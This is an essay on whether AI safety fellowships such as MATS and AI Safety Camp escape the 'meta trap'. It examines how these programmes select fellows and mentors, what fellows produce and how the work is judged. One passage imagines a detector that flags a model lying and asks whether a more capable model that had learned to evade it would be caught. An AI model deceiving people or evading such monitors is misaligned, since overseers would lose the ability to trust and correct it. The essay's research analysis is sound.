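# Do AI safety research fellowships avoid the meta trap? Research output as feedback on field-building

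## The meta trap and the case for research fellowships

AI safety is the field of research and policy work aimed at keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of the field's money goes to finding and training people to work in it, partly through research fellowships. These are fixed-term programmes in which fellows carry out a research project under a mentor. Fellows usually produce something such as a paper, code or a policy memo, and the organisers hope that many of them will stay in the field.

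Two well-known examples are MATS and AI Safety Camp. MATS, a nonprofit whose name was originally short for Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars, brings fellows to Berkeley and London for 10 to 12 weeks to work with mentors from AI companies and independent research groups. It gives them a stipend, housing and computing power. Its stated purpose is to relieve a shortage of talent in AI security and AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend). AI Safety Camp runs online for about three months. Its participants form teams around projects the organisers have selected, meet weekly, plan their own working hours and present their results at the end.

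In 2015, members of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, warned that people who specialise in recruiting and training can expand a movement for years without showing that it achieves anything. They were criticising their own movement, but organisers of research fellowships face the same criticism. Fellowships may be able to answer it, because fellows produce research that outsiders can read and criticise.

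### The meta trap

Object-level work is work directly on a problem, such as handing out bed nets to fight malaria or, in AI safety, doing research or policy work meant to make AI safer. Meta work is meant to increase the amount or quality of object-level work, for example by recruiting, training or fundraising. Its attraction is leverage, because if a dollar spent on fundraising brings two dollars to a bed-net charity, it does more against malaria than a dollar given directly to the charity.

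The phrase "meta trap" comes from *EA risks falling into a "meta trap". But we can avoid it* (2015), an essay by Peter Wildeford (then writing as Peter Hurford). He accepted the argument that meta work has leverage, and he funded meta organisations himself. But, following the journalist Dylan Matthews, he worried that the movement could become "really good at expanding itself but not necessarily good at actually helping people". As a student he had joked about a "Club Club" whose meetings would only be about advertising the club and keeping its members, and on bad days he feared that effective altruism might become one.

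Much of the essay concerns chains of steps between a donation and the good it does. In Wildeford's example, a donor pays someone to look for volunteer mentors. The mentors advise new university chapters, which attract students, who graduate and give to effective charities. Wildeford counted five steps between the donation and any good done, and admitted that he had funded a version of this plan. Each step can multiply the benefit, but the plan can also fail at any of them.

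Consider an AI safety example with invented numbers. Suppose that $100,000 pays one researcher for a year. A donor could instead give the money to an organisation that hires a recruiter. The recruiter must then find capable student organisers, the organisers must start groups that last, the groups must attract students who would not have entered the field anyway, and those students must find research posts. If each of these four steps has a 70% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance that all four succeed is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. If success yields ten years of research, the expected return is 2.4 years, against one year from paying the researcher directly. Funding the recruiter therefore produces more research on average, but about three times in four it produces none.

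If the chance at each step is instead 50%, the chain works about 6% of the time, the expected return falls to 0.6 years, and the direct grant is the better choice. The break-even point is about 56% per step. A donor who is moderately too optimistic about every step can therefore choose wrongly, and it may take years before anyone can count the researchers and discover the mistake.

Rohin Shah, who was then coordinating local effective altruism groups, discussed this compounding of errors in *Thoughts on the "Meta Trap"* (2016). He pointed out that if every organisation along a chain overrates its own effect, the estimate at the top will be far too high. He was less worried about the Club Club, since nearly every chain does end in some object-level work. He also thought the all-or-nothing picture was too harsh for an organisation that supports many projects, because they are unlikely to all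 fail. He worried more about the measures people use along the way. A team that supports local groups might count how many groups are large, and the groups might become "large" by counting vaguely interested students as members. He did not think things had gone that far, but he found milder versions plausible. In a comment on the post, a reader named Howie suggested that object-level work might have better feedback loops, so a movement that did more of it would learn faster.

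In 2015 a reader asked Wildeford how anyone could tell that a movement was falling into the meta trap. He proposed two measures: the share of money that goes to meta work, and the average number of levels between funded projects and direct impact, weighted by funding. If $10 million goes to a project one level up and $1 million to a project three levels up, the plain average is 2 and the weighted average is about 1.2. Neither measure depends on the quality of the object-level work, so a movement could score well on both while funding worthless research. Another commenter's warning sign, "lots of excitement, little in the way of new or surprising successes", is vaguer but at least concerns results. Object-level feedback is information that comes from judging the work itself rather than from attendance, satisfaction or growth, and fellowships seem well placed to get it.

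### How much meta work, and which kind

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, thought readers had drawn the wrong lesson. In *Why we need more meta*, Todd (2015) granted that Wildeford's arguments should make a newcomer more sceptical of meta charities. But he wrote that people who ran such charities already knew these arguments, and that nobody wanted a movement made up entirely of meta work. He thought Wildeford had not settled the important questions, which were where the balance lay and whether it leaned too far.

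Todd estimated that meta work took less than 5% of the movement's resources. In 2014 donors had given about $40 million on the recommendations of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, while meta activities had cost a couple of million. He guessed that 10 to 20% would be about right. Wildeford aimed to split his donations evenly between meta and direct work, and Todd pointed out that if the whole movement did the same, meta spending would have to grow tenfold. A reader added up organisations' budgets and got $3.2 million for meta work and $62 million for direct work, also about 5%, with another $2.1 million that was hard to classify. Wildeford replied that he had been writing for readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, who he thought liked meta work much more than ordinary donors did.

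Todd was right about quantity, since a list of ways meta work can fail does not tell anyone how much of it to fund. He could also point to large successes, such as GiveWell, which had spent millions and gained a foundation with billions as a partner. But the trap is also a claim about knowledge, and his reply does not refute that claim. The people running a training programme may have no idea whether it does any good, even if their movement spends 5% on meta work. Todd's figures also describe effective altruism a decade ago, when much of the money went to global health, so they do not settle the right balance for AI safety in 2026.

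Todd also objected to Wildeford's definition, which left out research into which causes deserve priority and marketing for a particular cause. That left only what Todd called "second level" meta work, which promotes effective altruism in the abstract in the hope that people will later do something good with it. First-level meta work promotes a specific cause, for instance by raising money for bed nets or persuading programmers to work on AI safety. By Todd's count, only one full-time organisation, some volunteers and a few projects were doing second-level work.

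In the comments on his post, Shah and someone from 80,000 Hours disagreed about whether the trap also covers first-level work. The commenter argued that most of the traps do not apply to promoting particular causes. Shah partly agreed, and had never meant to include organisations that recommend specific opportunities. But he argued that a group that raises money for a named charity can still fail at one of the links, and still has to guess what its donors would have done otherwise.

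Shah has the better of this, I think, is the natural verdict for anyone who looks at how people check such work.

 

Some first-level work is easy to check. A commenter on Wildeford's essay noted that Charity Science, a group that ran fundraising experiments, could count the money it moved and compare the total with targets it had set in advance, which is harder for most other meta activities. The difficulty depends on how many steps go unchecked and how well people understand the final result. Fundraisers like Charity Science sent money to charities that GiveWell had already assessed, whereas a fellowship produces research whose value someone still has to work out.

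### Research and researchers

MATS and AI Safety Camp both serve a single cause, so the training they give is first-level meta work. Fellows' projects are object-level work, though the boundary between the two is unclear. A commenter on Wildeford's essay asked whether developing an Ebola vaccine counts as object-level work, or only distributing it. The same question applies to AI safety papers, which may protect nobody until a developer or a government acts on them.

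A fellowship therefore has two products, the research done during the programme and the researcher who leaves it. MATS advertises both on its website. It reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, and it lists more than 215 publications, more than 17,000 citations and an h-index of 59 (59 publications with at least 59 citations each). One product can succeed without the other. A fellow may write a weak paper but learn enough from it to do excellent work three years later, or write a strong paper on a mentor's idea and then leave the field.

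A donor who funds a fellowship can see within a few months whether it produced a paper. The fellow's later contribution is further removed from the donation, because the fellow has to find a job, stay in the field and do useful work there.

Critics of movement-building in AI safety worried mainly about people. In 2023 MATS responded to concerns that training programmes produce more aspiring researchers than there are jobs, that they send talent into making AI more capable, and that they fill the field with newcomers who defer too much to their mentors. Its defence was also mostly about people. Three alumni had started teams or organisations that could hire others, including Apollo Research, and MATS counted alumni who returned to academia or industry as successes if they did more alignment-relevant work or gained skills for a later move into alignment. It also judged one additional safety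 researcher to be worth 5 to 10 typical AI capabilities researchers, a ratio nobody could confirm by reading fellows' papers. The part of the defence that concerned research was a requirement that each fellow write a plan explaining what threat the project addresses, how the work would reduce it, and what the fellow would produce by when.

Some fellows now do no research in the ordinary sense. MATS opened a track for founders and field-builders with its autumn 2026 cohort, scheduled for 28 September to 4 December. MATS's *Founding and Field Building* page justifies the track by saying that the field has more promising ideas than people able to manage organisations, and more money than it can readily spend. MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)* stream includes an optional project to get more exceptional people into AI safety work. There, MATS trains a recruiter, who recruits researchers, who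 may then do research, so the programme is two levels above the object-level work. The shortage of managers may be real, but Wildeford wanted people to examine this kind of chain hardest, and the fellow's project produces no research that would help them do so. AI Safety Camp has a similar mix of projects. Its 2026 edition included a project to start a YouTube channel of short videos, and the camp also invites projects to stop harmful AI development, such as organising technology workers to build bargaining power.

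### The argument in five premises

For the fellows who do research, the case that a fellowship escapes the meta trap depends on five premises:

1. The programme ends in work that people can inspect.
2. Competent people outside the programme can tell whether the work is good.
3. Their judgement arrives soon enough to be of use.
4. The quality of the work reflects the effect of the programme.
5. Funders or organisers change their decisions because of the judgement.

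If all five hold, a programme that produces poor research will find out and either improve or lose its funding, but any one of them can fail while the other four hold.

A fellow who spends the programme recruiting has no research to inspect. If a fellow does produce research, outsiders may disagree about its worth. When MATS was asked in 2023 what counted as good alignment research, it replied that the question was very complicated and deserved its own post. Evaluators could count papers instead, but the count becomes a poorer guide to the papers' value once fellows aim at publication for its own sake.

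Timing makes it hard even for a programme that wants to learn from its fellows' research. MATS moved to three fellowships a year with its autumn 2026 cohort. Applications for the winter 2027 cohort closed on 6 September 2026, three weeks before the autumn fellows were due to start, so no assessment of the autumn research could have shaped the winter call for applicants. An assessment could still shape later calls if reviewers reach a view within a year or so.

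The fourth premise would fail if fellows had produced equally good research without the programme. MATS wrote in 2023 that its mentors generally chose highly capable people already involved in AI or machine learning, and that its median participant was a master's or doctoral student. Good papers from such people may be better evidence of selection than of training. The fifth premise could fail even if reviewers are competent, prompt and right about a programme's effect, since a funder can still renew the grant because the programme is growing.

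All five premises concern the research, so the argument that a programme avoids the meta trap holds only to the extent that its funders are paying for research. If they are paying mainly for researchers, the argument must also assume that the quality of a three-month project predicts the quality of its author's work over the following years. MATS itself cited the difficulty of recognising truly promising researchers in two months as a reason for offering some fellows a four-month extension.

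## What the programmes produce and who can judge it

MATS ran its largest programme so far in summer 2026, and about 2,200 people applied for about 120 places. Before any fellow had produced research, other people had judged the applicants, the mentors and many of the project ideas.

### How applicants become fellows

The most detailed account of this selection is the MATS selection analysis (2026), a set of 31 unsigned web reports dated 10 May 2026. MATS does not appear to have acknowledged the analysis publicly. It is probably genuine, because it draws on application records and mentors' scores that only someone with access to MATS's files could have, and its offer rate of 5.7% fits the 4–7% that MATS quotes in its advice to applicants. An AI system seems to have done much of the work, since one report, *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, cites a file called CLAUDE.md,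 the usual name for the instructions that users give to Anthropic's coding assistant.

The conclusions need more caution than the raw counts, because many samples are small and some summaries contradict the tables beneath them. In the summary of *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, application data explain less than 25% of the variation in mentors' scores, but the table shows 34% for one cohort (67 fellows) and 26% for another (55 fellows). *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* describes the correlations between research plan scores and later publications as "generally positive", yet two of the six are negative and none exceeds 0.08. The counts can also differ between reports: 638 applicants in the largest track reached the mentors in one and 791 in another, apparently because the two define that stage differently.

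*B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the fullest count. Applicants described their background and chose one or more research tracks. A large language model (LLM) screened out those who clearly fell short, and 1,991 of 2,203 passed. An LLM then graded the remaining applications against a rubric, and 804 people went on to apply to individual mentors. The analysis often gives "about 600" for this stage, which is roughly the number in the empirical track, where fellows run machine-learning experiments. Mentors tested, interviewed or otherwise considered 519 people and ranked 189 of them. MATS made 126 offers and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

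In the empirical track, the LLM's grades fed into a single score with a maximum of 4:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Half of the technical mark came from machine-learning engineering, 30% from software engineering and 20% from mathematics. The formula also favoured applicants whose past work resembled the mentors' work. It multiplied the research mark by 1 if the applicant's experience directly matched what the mentors do, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant. An applicant with top marks in everything would score 4 with directly relevant research and 3.2 with distant research.

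The score agreed with the mentors' choices only moderately. Among empirical applicants who reached the mentors, *A1* estimates that an applicant ranked by at least one mentor had a higher score than an unranked applicant about 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* compared the score with results on a take-home test that Anthropic had designed. The correlation among 87 applicants was 0.05, or practically nothing, but all of them had already passed the earlier stages, which makes any correlation harder to see. These figures measure how well an LLM's grades match other people's opinions of an applicant. They cannot show whether the applicants the mentors chose went on to do the best research.

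Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, selects his fellows by watching them do research. For summer 2026, MATS (2025) announced a five-week online trial for his top 32 or so candidates, of whom about 8 would join the twelve-week programme. Nanda could judge several weeks of work, while most mentors had to rely on applications, interviews and shorter tests. The drawback is that about two dozen people spend five weeks on the trial without getting a place with him, although at least one other mentor, Arthur Conmy, planned to interview some of them.

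The winter 2027 MATS application has more standardised tests. All applicants take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who advance in the empirical track may also take a three-to-five-hour coding assessment and a test of research taste, meaning judgement about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Mentors still decide whom they would accept, and a matching process combines their rankings with applicants' preferences.

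### How MATS chooses mentors

A fellow's project usually falls within the mentor's research agenda, so the choice of mentors largely determines what MATS produces. For winter 2024–25, MATS had 87 prospective mentors who together wanted 223 fellows, but it expected to take 80. Its staff are not experts in every branch of AI safety, so they turned to experts for advice. They listed about 100 possible advisers, invited about 30 and recruited the 12 who were available. Those 12 came from AI companies' safety teams, research nonprofits, policy think tanks and grantmakers.

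Advisers concentrated on applicants in fields they knew. They rated each applicant from 1 to 10 and could suggest how many fellows the applicant should supervise. The typical applicant had four reviewers. As a rule, MATS accepted anyone with an average of 7 or more, and it took some of those between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research and offset possible biases among its advisers. It also admitted one late applicant because that person was very prominent in the field.

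Mentor selection changed the mix of research. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI models, were 28% of the applicants but 18% of the accepted mentors. Oversight and control researchers, who study how to supervise AI systems and limit the damage from untrustworthy ones, rose from 21% to 29%. In the end, 38 mentors took 77 fellows.

MATS selects advisers, who select mentors, who select fellows, who often select their own projects. It calls this a "chain of trust". A mistake at the start carries through to the end, which is the weakness Wildeford saw in meta work. If the advisers overrate one kind of research, they will favour mentors who do it, the mentors will favour fellows who want to do it, and the resulting papers will look good to any reader who shares the advisers' view. The advisers' ratings cannot expose this error, though criticism from people who don't share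 their view could.

When MATS published its method, a commenter objected that statistics about the advisers' fields did not let anyone audit the chain, and suggested naming the advisers. MATS replied that anonymity made the ratings franker. It later named ten of the twelve, withholding the names of the two who had asked for privacy. The list includes Nanda and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, both of whom mentor MATS fellows. MATS ignored advisers' ratings of their own applications. Using mentors as advisers is hard to avoid in a small field, but it means that some of the people best qualified to criticise MATS research have helped to shape it.

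### The research phase and the extension

The winter 2027 MATS cohort will run for 12 weeks, from 19 January to 10 April. MATS will pay each fellow $6,400 a month, or $19,200 in all, and provide a computing budget of up to $8,000 a month for non-technical work and $16,000 for technical work. The autumn 2026 cohort, now under way, lasts ten weeks. MATS pays its fellows $5,000 a month and provides $8,000 a month for computing.

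How much a fellow shapes the project varies from mentor to mentor. MATS's *Summer 2026* page describes a "megastream", a large group of mentors who share one application. In the first week, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects to its fellows, who have about a week to try some out before stating their preferences. The researcher who pitched a project becomes its main mentor and sets its milestones. Another group, which builds cybersecurity benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems), sets the direction and lets the fellow decide how to pursue it. Fellows in a more theoretical stream agree on a topic with their mentor by about the second week. The central idea of a fellow's paper may therefore come from the mentor, as it usually will in the megastream.

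MATS fellows meet their mentors for at least an hour a week, and a research manager helps them plan and deal with obstacles. They submit a research plan about halfway through and present a poster at a symposium at the end of the 12 weeks. MATS can therefore count on having a plan and a poster to judge by then, but a paper may still be months away.

Fellows can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months, currently on $7,680 a month. According to MATS (2026), admission depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's plan and poster. MATS accepts about 80% of those who apply, and about 75% of all fellows stay on. It estimates that the extension makes up about 60% of the time fellows spend with MATS. This is consistent with six-month extensions, since fellows would then average 4.5 months in the extension and 3 months in the main programme. If every extension lasted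 a year, the share would be 75%.

Research that carries the MATS name therefore often comes from people whom MATS has selected twice and funded for nine months or more. The longer funding also means that evidence about their work comes later. A summer 2026 fellow who stays on for 6 to 12 months will finish between March and September 2027. If they then submit a paper to a conference that takes four months to decide, they will get the decision between July 2027 and January 2028. MATS runs three cohorts a year, so it will have chosen at least three more by then. Some fellows finish sooner, but MATS said after its summer 2023 programme that it is hard to evaluate a fellow's research and career until 3 to 12 months after the programme ends.

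### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp builds each team around a project idea. Prospective leads propose projects to the organisers and do not need a fully formed research plan at that point. The organisers help develop the ideas they accept. Project leads then review the applications to their own teams and choose the members. A year of a PhD, a research internship at an AI safety organisation, or an earlier fellowship such as MATS or the camp itself qualifies someone to lead. Leads of projects to stop harmful AI development need to have overseen similar work or have a solid plan for recruiting people who have.

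AI Safety Camp's selection is looser than that at MATS, where a mentor has to satisfy several advisers. It also gives unfashionable ideas a better chance. The camp cites the variety of its projects as a reason to support it, arguing that funders who are unsure which approach to AI safety will work should pay for several. A commenter on its funding appeal relayed someone else's complaint that the scope was far too broad. The commenter liked the range of projects but guessed that it made the case for funding harder to make, and suggested letting donors fund only some types of work, such as technical research but not advocacy.

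The 11th edition ran from January to April 2026. The Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*, a third-party listing, lists 27 projects and a commitment of 10 hours a week for participants. When the organisers were raising money for it, they said that $40,000 plus money left over from earlier camps would cover 25 projects without stipends. With $300,000, they said, they could run 40 projects for more than 150 people and offer stipends of $1,500 to leads and $1,000 to team members who needed them. The larger budget comes to about $2,000 a person, less than a third of one month's stipend at MATS. The gap is smaller per hour of work. At 10 hours a week for 12 weeks, the camp's whole budget comes to about $17 an hour, while a MATS fellow's stipend comes to $40 an hour, not counting housing, computing and staff.

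AI Safety Camp publishes a list of what each project produced. The results of its tenth edition, in early 2025, included papers, resources for the AI safety community and grants for follow-up research. The camp counts about $1.4 million in later grants to projects that began there. Nearly two thirds went to two projects. One received $594,000 for policy proposals on high-risk AI, and the other, led by one of the camp's organisers, received $305,000 to study whether advanced AI can be controlled at all. Such grants show that funders with no obligation to the camp expected further useful work from a project. They are weaker evidence that the project produced useful work in its first three months, and a movement that counted incoming money as success would be close to the trap Wildeford described.

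### Papers and forum posts

Fellows in these programmes mainly produce papers, forum posts, code and policy memos, which differ in who can judge them and how soon.

| Output | Who can judge it | How long it takes | What the verdict can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Peer reviewers, then other researchers | Months for acceptance, years for influence | Whether the result makes AI safer, and who had the idea |
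| Forum post | Readers who vote and comment | Days | Errors in work that no expert happens to read |
| Code | People who run it or build on it | Hours to rerun, months or years for reuse | Whether the tool answers a useful question |
| Policy memo | Officials and policy specialists | Months or years | Private influence, and whether the advice was good |

A paper gets the most formal scrutiny. At a large machine-learning conference such as NeurIPS, several reviewers read each submission and the organisers announce decisions after about four months. Reviewers ask whether the work is new and whether the evidence supports the claims. Suppose a fellow trains a detector that reads a model's internal activity and flags when the model is lying. Reviewers can check whether the fellow compared it with simpler methods and tested it on fresh examples. They have much less evidence about whether it would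 catch a more capable model that had learned to evade it, or whether any AI company would use it. A safety team at such a company could say more about both, but it may never publish its opinion.

A mathematician can likewise verify a proof in a theoretical paper without knowing whether its assumptions describe any AI system that people will build. On the *Summer 2026* page, the mentor of a stream on the foundations of trust in AI warns that applicants with mathematical depth but no philosophy might struggle to see which theorems are useful. Reviewers with the same background would have the same difficulty.

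Authorship is also a poor guide to what the fellow contributed. Megastream projects that continue after the programme usually lead to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author. This normally means that the fellow did most of the work, but it doesn't show who chose the question or fixed the experiment when it failed. Readers can judge the research without knowing this, but they need to know it to predict what the fellow will do without the mentor.

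Forum posts get a response much faster and are easier to correct than most journal articles. Fellows can post on LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum, where many AI safety researchers discuss unfinished work, and readers may find a flaw the same day. Fellows can also post negative results and small findings that would be hard to publish at a conference. The dispute over MATS's anonymous advisers took place in the comments on a forum post and ended with MATS publishing most of the names.

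But nobody assigns reviewers to a forum post. A famous author or a topical subject attracts readers, while a careful post on a narrow question may get two comments and a handful of votes, from which its author can learn almost nothing. Votes also mix judgements of quality with agreement, interest and gratitude. Posts serve as credentials too, and MATS advises applicants to publish them to build a track record and get strong references. A recruiter can learn from a post how its author thinks, even if nobody uses the finding.

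### Code

Code allows a more direct test because other people can run it. The easiest check is to rerun the author's program on the same data and see whether it reproduces the published numbers. This may take hours, and it catches missing files, reporting mistakes and results that depend on a lucky random seed. In a full replication, another team writes its own version or tries the method on different models to see whether the result holds. That can take months, and few researchers have a reason to do it unless they want to build on the work.

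Reuse is the best evidence that code is useful to others. Downloads are weak evidence, since many people download tools they never use. The evidence is stronger if another group chooses the tool for its own experiments, reports bugs and keeps using it. According to the *Summer 2026* page, applicants to one MATS mentor's stream on controlling untrusted AI systems should ideally know Inspect or ControlArena, two open-source tools associated with the UK's AI Security Institute. The page doesn't present either tool as a fellow's work, but if other groups came to expect newcomers to know a fellow's tool, that would be strong evidence of its usefulness.

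Habermolt, a tool by Oscar Duys and Joseph Low, is at a much earlier stage. They worked on it at the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship in Cape Town, a three-month programme for ten fellows that ended in April 2026, and presented it at a closing event for more than 80 guests. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, the tool explores whether AI agents can draw out people's views and represent them faithfully in discussion with other agents.

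A demonstration can show an audience that the software runs and that the idea is interesting, but not whether the agents represent people's views faithfully. To test that, another team could ask people for their views on a contested question, let the agents deliberate for them, and then have each person rate how fairly the agent represented them. The team should include people with unusual or half-formed opinions, since an agent could do well on average by giving everyone a conventional view. If the results held up, reuse by groups that run public consultations would show that the tool also meets a need. The foundation's account, published in June 2026, describes the presentation but gives no figures for outside use or replication. Two months is too soon to expect them, so their absence does not count against Habermolt.

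Unlike MATS, the Cape Town fellowship has a funder that is closely involved in the research. The foundation co-funded the programme with other donors, provided research oversight, and had a staff member, Lewis Hammond, among the mentors. Such a funder can judge the projects directly and has less need of paper counts, but it also has a stake in the projects' success. Hammond was also one of the advisers who rated prospective mentors for MATS, which again shows how few people do this kind of judging.

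Successful code can still do little for safety. A well-made benchmark may measure something that does not matter, and a good tool for training or testing models can also help developers make their products more capable. Some useful code has to stay private because publishing it could help an attacker. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists tracks on biological risk and on the security of AI infrastructure, where fellows may test AI models for dangerous biological abilities or study how someone could steal a model. If the fellows withhold their methods, only a few trusted people can check the results, and the programme cannot use some of its best evidence to make its case publicly.

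### Policy memos

Policy work is the hardest of the four to judge from outside. A policy memo sets out a problem for officials or companies and recommends what they should do. Other specialists can check within weeks whether it gets the law right, whether the recommendation would work and whether someone has already tried it. But the memo is meant to change a decision, and the people who make that decision may not explain why.

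ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, England, does a large share of this work. Of the 24 people in ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*, 17 are in its governance or technical governance groups. Some of their projects are clearly meant for particular institutions. Prakriti Bandhan is studying how providers should decide which systemic risks are acceptable under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anastasia Gnatenko is designing a way to report AI incidents in British public services. An evaluator could check in a year whether regulators, companies or ministries had adopted anything similar. This would be much harder for a project on China's role in global AI governance, which might inform many people without changing any particular document.

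Even when a memo has a clear addressee, it may be unclear whose advice shaped the policy. Officials often hear the same proposal from several organisations, and the final text rarely credits any of them. A fellow may also have given the advice in private, or written a passage that appeared under a minister's name. To trace a memo's influence, an evaluator would compare drafts from before and after it, look for wording that first appeared in it, and ask the officials involved. Without such evidence, a programme can claim too much credit when a popular idea becomes law, or get too little when a memo persuades an official to drop a bad clause that the public never sees.

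A programme's influence can be partly traced in the case of AI Standards Lab, which began as a project at AI Safety Camp. Its members later worked on technical standards for AI in the European Union. Companies can use such standards to show that they comply with EU law, so a weak standard could let them meet the letter of the law with little effort. In January 2025 Ariel Gil, who worked at the lab, wrote in support of AI Safety Camp's funding appeal that without the project the standards "would be a lot weaker". He also guessed that without it he would have started full-time work in the field at least a year later.

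Gil was well placed to know what the lab had contributed, so his statement is some evidence, but he was also recommending the camp to donors and judging his own team's work. To confirm his claim, someone would need to identify which provisions the lab proposed, whether the drafting committee accepted them, and whether other members would have proposed them anyway. Committees do much of this work in unpublished drafts, so an outsider would probably need help from another participant. His estimate about his career is a separate claim, which could be right even if the committee had ignored all the lab's proposals.

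Stronger wording would not show whether the work made AI safer. The standards were unfinished when Gil wrote, and their effect depends on whether companies follow them and what those companies would have done otherwise. Evidence of that effect could take years to appear, well after a three-month camp project ends.

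## How mentors and reviewers judge fellows during the programme

Papers from a MATS cohort may take a year or more to appear, but MATS gets two kinds of judgement during the programme. Reviewers grade the research plan that each fellow writes, and mentors score their fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment. If these scores tracked the value of the research or the promise of the researcher, MATS could notice a weak cohort in time to act.

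### Research plans and mentor evaluations

In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues describe how ten MATS alumni used a rubric to grade an early version of the research plan, in which fellows link their project to a threat from AI. The median score was 76 out of 100. MATS used the grades to give fellows feedback, to measure its own success and occasionally to decide who could continue into the extension.

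Plan reviewers judge research that mostly hasn't been done yet. They can tell whether the argument is coherent and how relevant the project is to the threat, but not whether the experiments will work. Their scores are mainly evidence about the research. Mentors know much more about the fellow, so their evaluations are mainly evidence about the researcher. In winter 2023–24, the median fellow reported that their mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them, or about 20 hours over the ten weeks. Mentors can see who thought of the decisive experiment and what the fellow did when the first one failed.

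Mentors give fairly high marks. According to *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, a report in the MATS selection analysis, the average of the four ratings was between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in each cohort from 6.0 to 9.0. In cohort 8.0, half of the fellows scored between 6.6 and 7.8. When scores are this close together, an average fellow with a generous mentor can easily outscore a good fellow with a strict one. The steady averages also don't show that the cohorts were equally good, because mentors who come to expect more will give the same 7 to better work.

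### Do the reviewers and mentors agree?

The selection analysis compares the two scores by rank correlation, which measures how similarly they order the fellows. Suppose that plan reviewers put five fellows in the order A, B, C, D, E, and that mentors' scores put them in the order B, A, D, C, E. Four fellows differ by one place and one does not differ at all, so the squared differences add up to 4. With n fellows and no ties, the rank correlation is

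ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation here is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. Ranks suit this comparison because MATS changed its grading scheme between cohorts. The average plan score was about 80 in cohort 8.0 and 2.8 in cohort 9.0, but a fellow's rank does not depend on the scale.

*Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports only small correlations (SRP and FRP are MATS's names for its research plans). The intervals below come from a standard approximation, which converts each correlation to z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors of about 1/√(n − 3) each, and converts the results back.

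| Cohort | Fellows | Rank correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 (winter 2024–25) | 72 | +0.23 | 0.00 to +0.44 |
| 8.0 (summer 2025) | 98 | +0.11 | −0.09 to +0.30 |
| 9.0 (winter 2026) | 86 | +0.06 | −0.15 to +0.27 |

The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, since fellows who share a mentor or a team are not independent cases.

The correlations in that analysis are poor evidence that MATS made its plan scores worse, though it may have. The summary describes them as "decreasing across cohorts" and points out that scores from the newest and most ambitious rubric match mentors' judgements least, but the intervals overlap almost entirely. If the true correlation had been the same in 7.0 and 9.0, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than a quarter of the time. Three equal correlations would also come out in descending order about one time in six.

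The correlation across the three cohorts combined is about 0.13, with an interval from roughly 0 to 0.25. At 0.13, a fellow's rank on one measure accounts for less than 2% of the variation in rank on the other.

Some of the disagreement must come from noise, because two reviewers will not always give a plan the same grade and a mentor's score may depend on how the last week went. A score's reliability is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between fellows. The observed correlation between two scores is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For a true correlation of 0.6 to shrink to 0.13, each score would have to be almost 80% noise. So either both scores are very unreliable or they measure largely different things.

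The two scores may well measure different things. A fellow can explain persuasively how a project reduces risk but run the experiments badly, or run them very well but have little to say about why the project matters. If the scores do measure different things, MATS should keep both but stop using either to check the other.

A low correlation between two measures cannot show which is less accurate, so it does not establish that mentor evaluations are the "cleaner instrument", as the summary calls them. A third measure could, such as ratings of the finished work by researchers who have no tie to MATS and do not know the scores. Publication is the only later outcome in the comparison, and plan scores barely correlate with whether a fellow published at all (+0.08, −0.03 and +0.04). Publication is a weak test, however, because fellows in cohort 9.0 had had only about six months to publish, and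 a reviewer may be right about the value of a project that no conference would accept.

### One rating or four

The four ratings that mentors give mostly rise and fall together. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* uses principal component analysis to find the weighted average of the ratings that captures as much of their variation as possible. This average would capture about 25% of the variation if the ratings were unrelated and all of it if they were identical. It captured 62%, 60%, 66% and 69% in cohorts 6.0 to 9.0, with similar weights on all four ratings. If every pair of ratings were equally correlated, these shares would imply correlations between about 0.47 and 0.59.

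The analysis's explanation for this is a halo effect, in which a mentor's overall impression of a fellow influences every rating. A mentor who enjoys working with someone may score their knowledge of AI safety highly without having tested it. But the same pattern would appear if mentors judged each quality accurately and the qualities were correlated. Fellows who care about AI safety may read more about it, and able researchers may learn a new field faster.

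MATS could separate the two explanations by having different people rate each quality. The mentor could rate research execution, while someone who had not spoken to the mentor interviewed the fellow about AI safety. If the two ratings still correlated at 0.5, fellows who were strong in one quality would tend to be strong in the other. If the correlation fell to 0.1, the mentor's overall impression would explain most of the original correlation.

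The summary also understates the second component, listing it as 10–15% of the variation when the table shows 21–23%, nearly as much as one whole rating contributes. Mentors may therefore distinguish at least two qualities, perhaps technical ability and motivation, though samples of around 100 fellows are too small to be sure.

### What applications predict

MATS would need less feedback during the programme if it could tell from applications who would do well. The evidence that it can is weak. In *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, application data account for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation (R-squared) in mentor evaluations in cohorts 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0.

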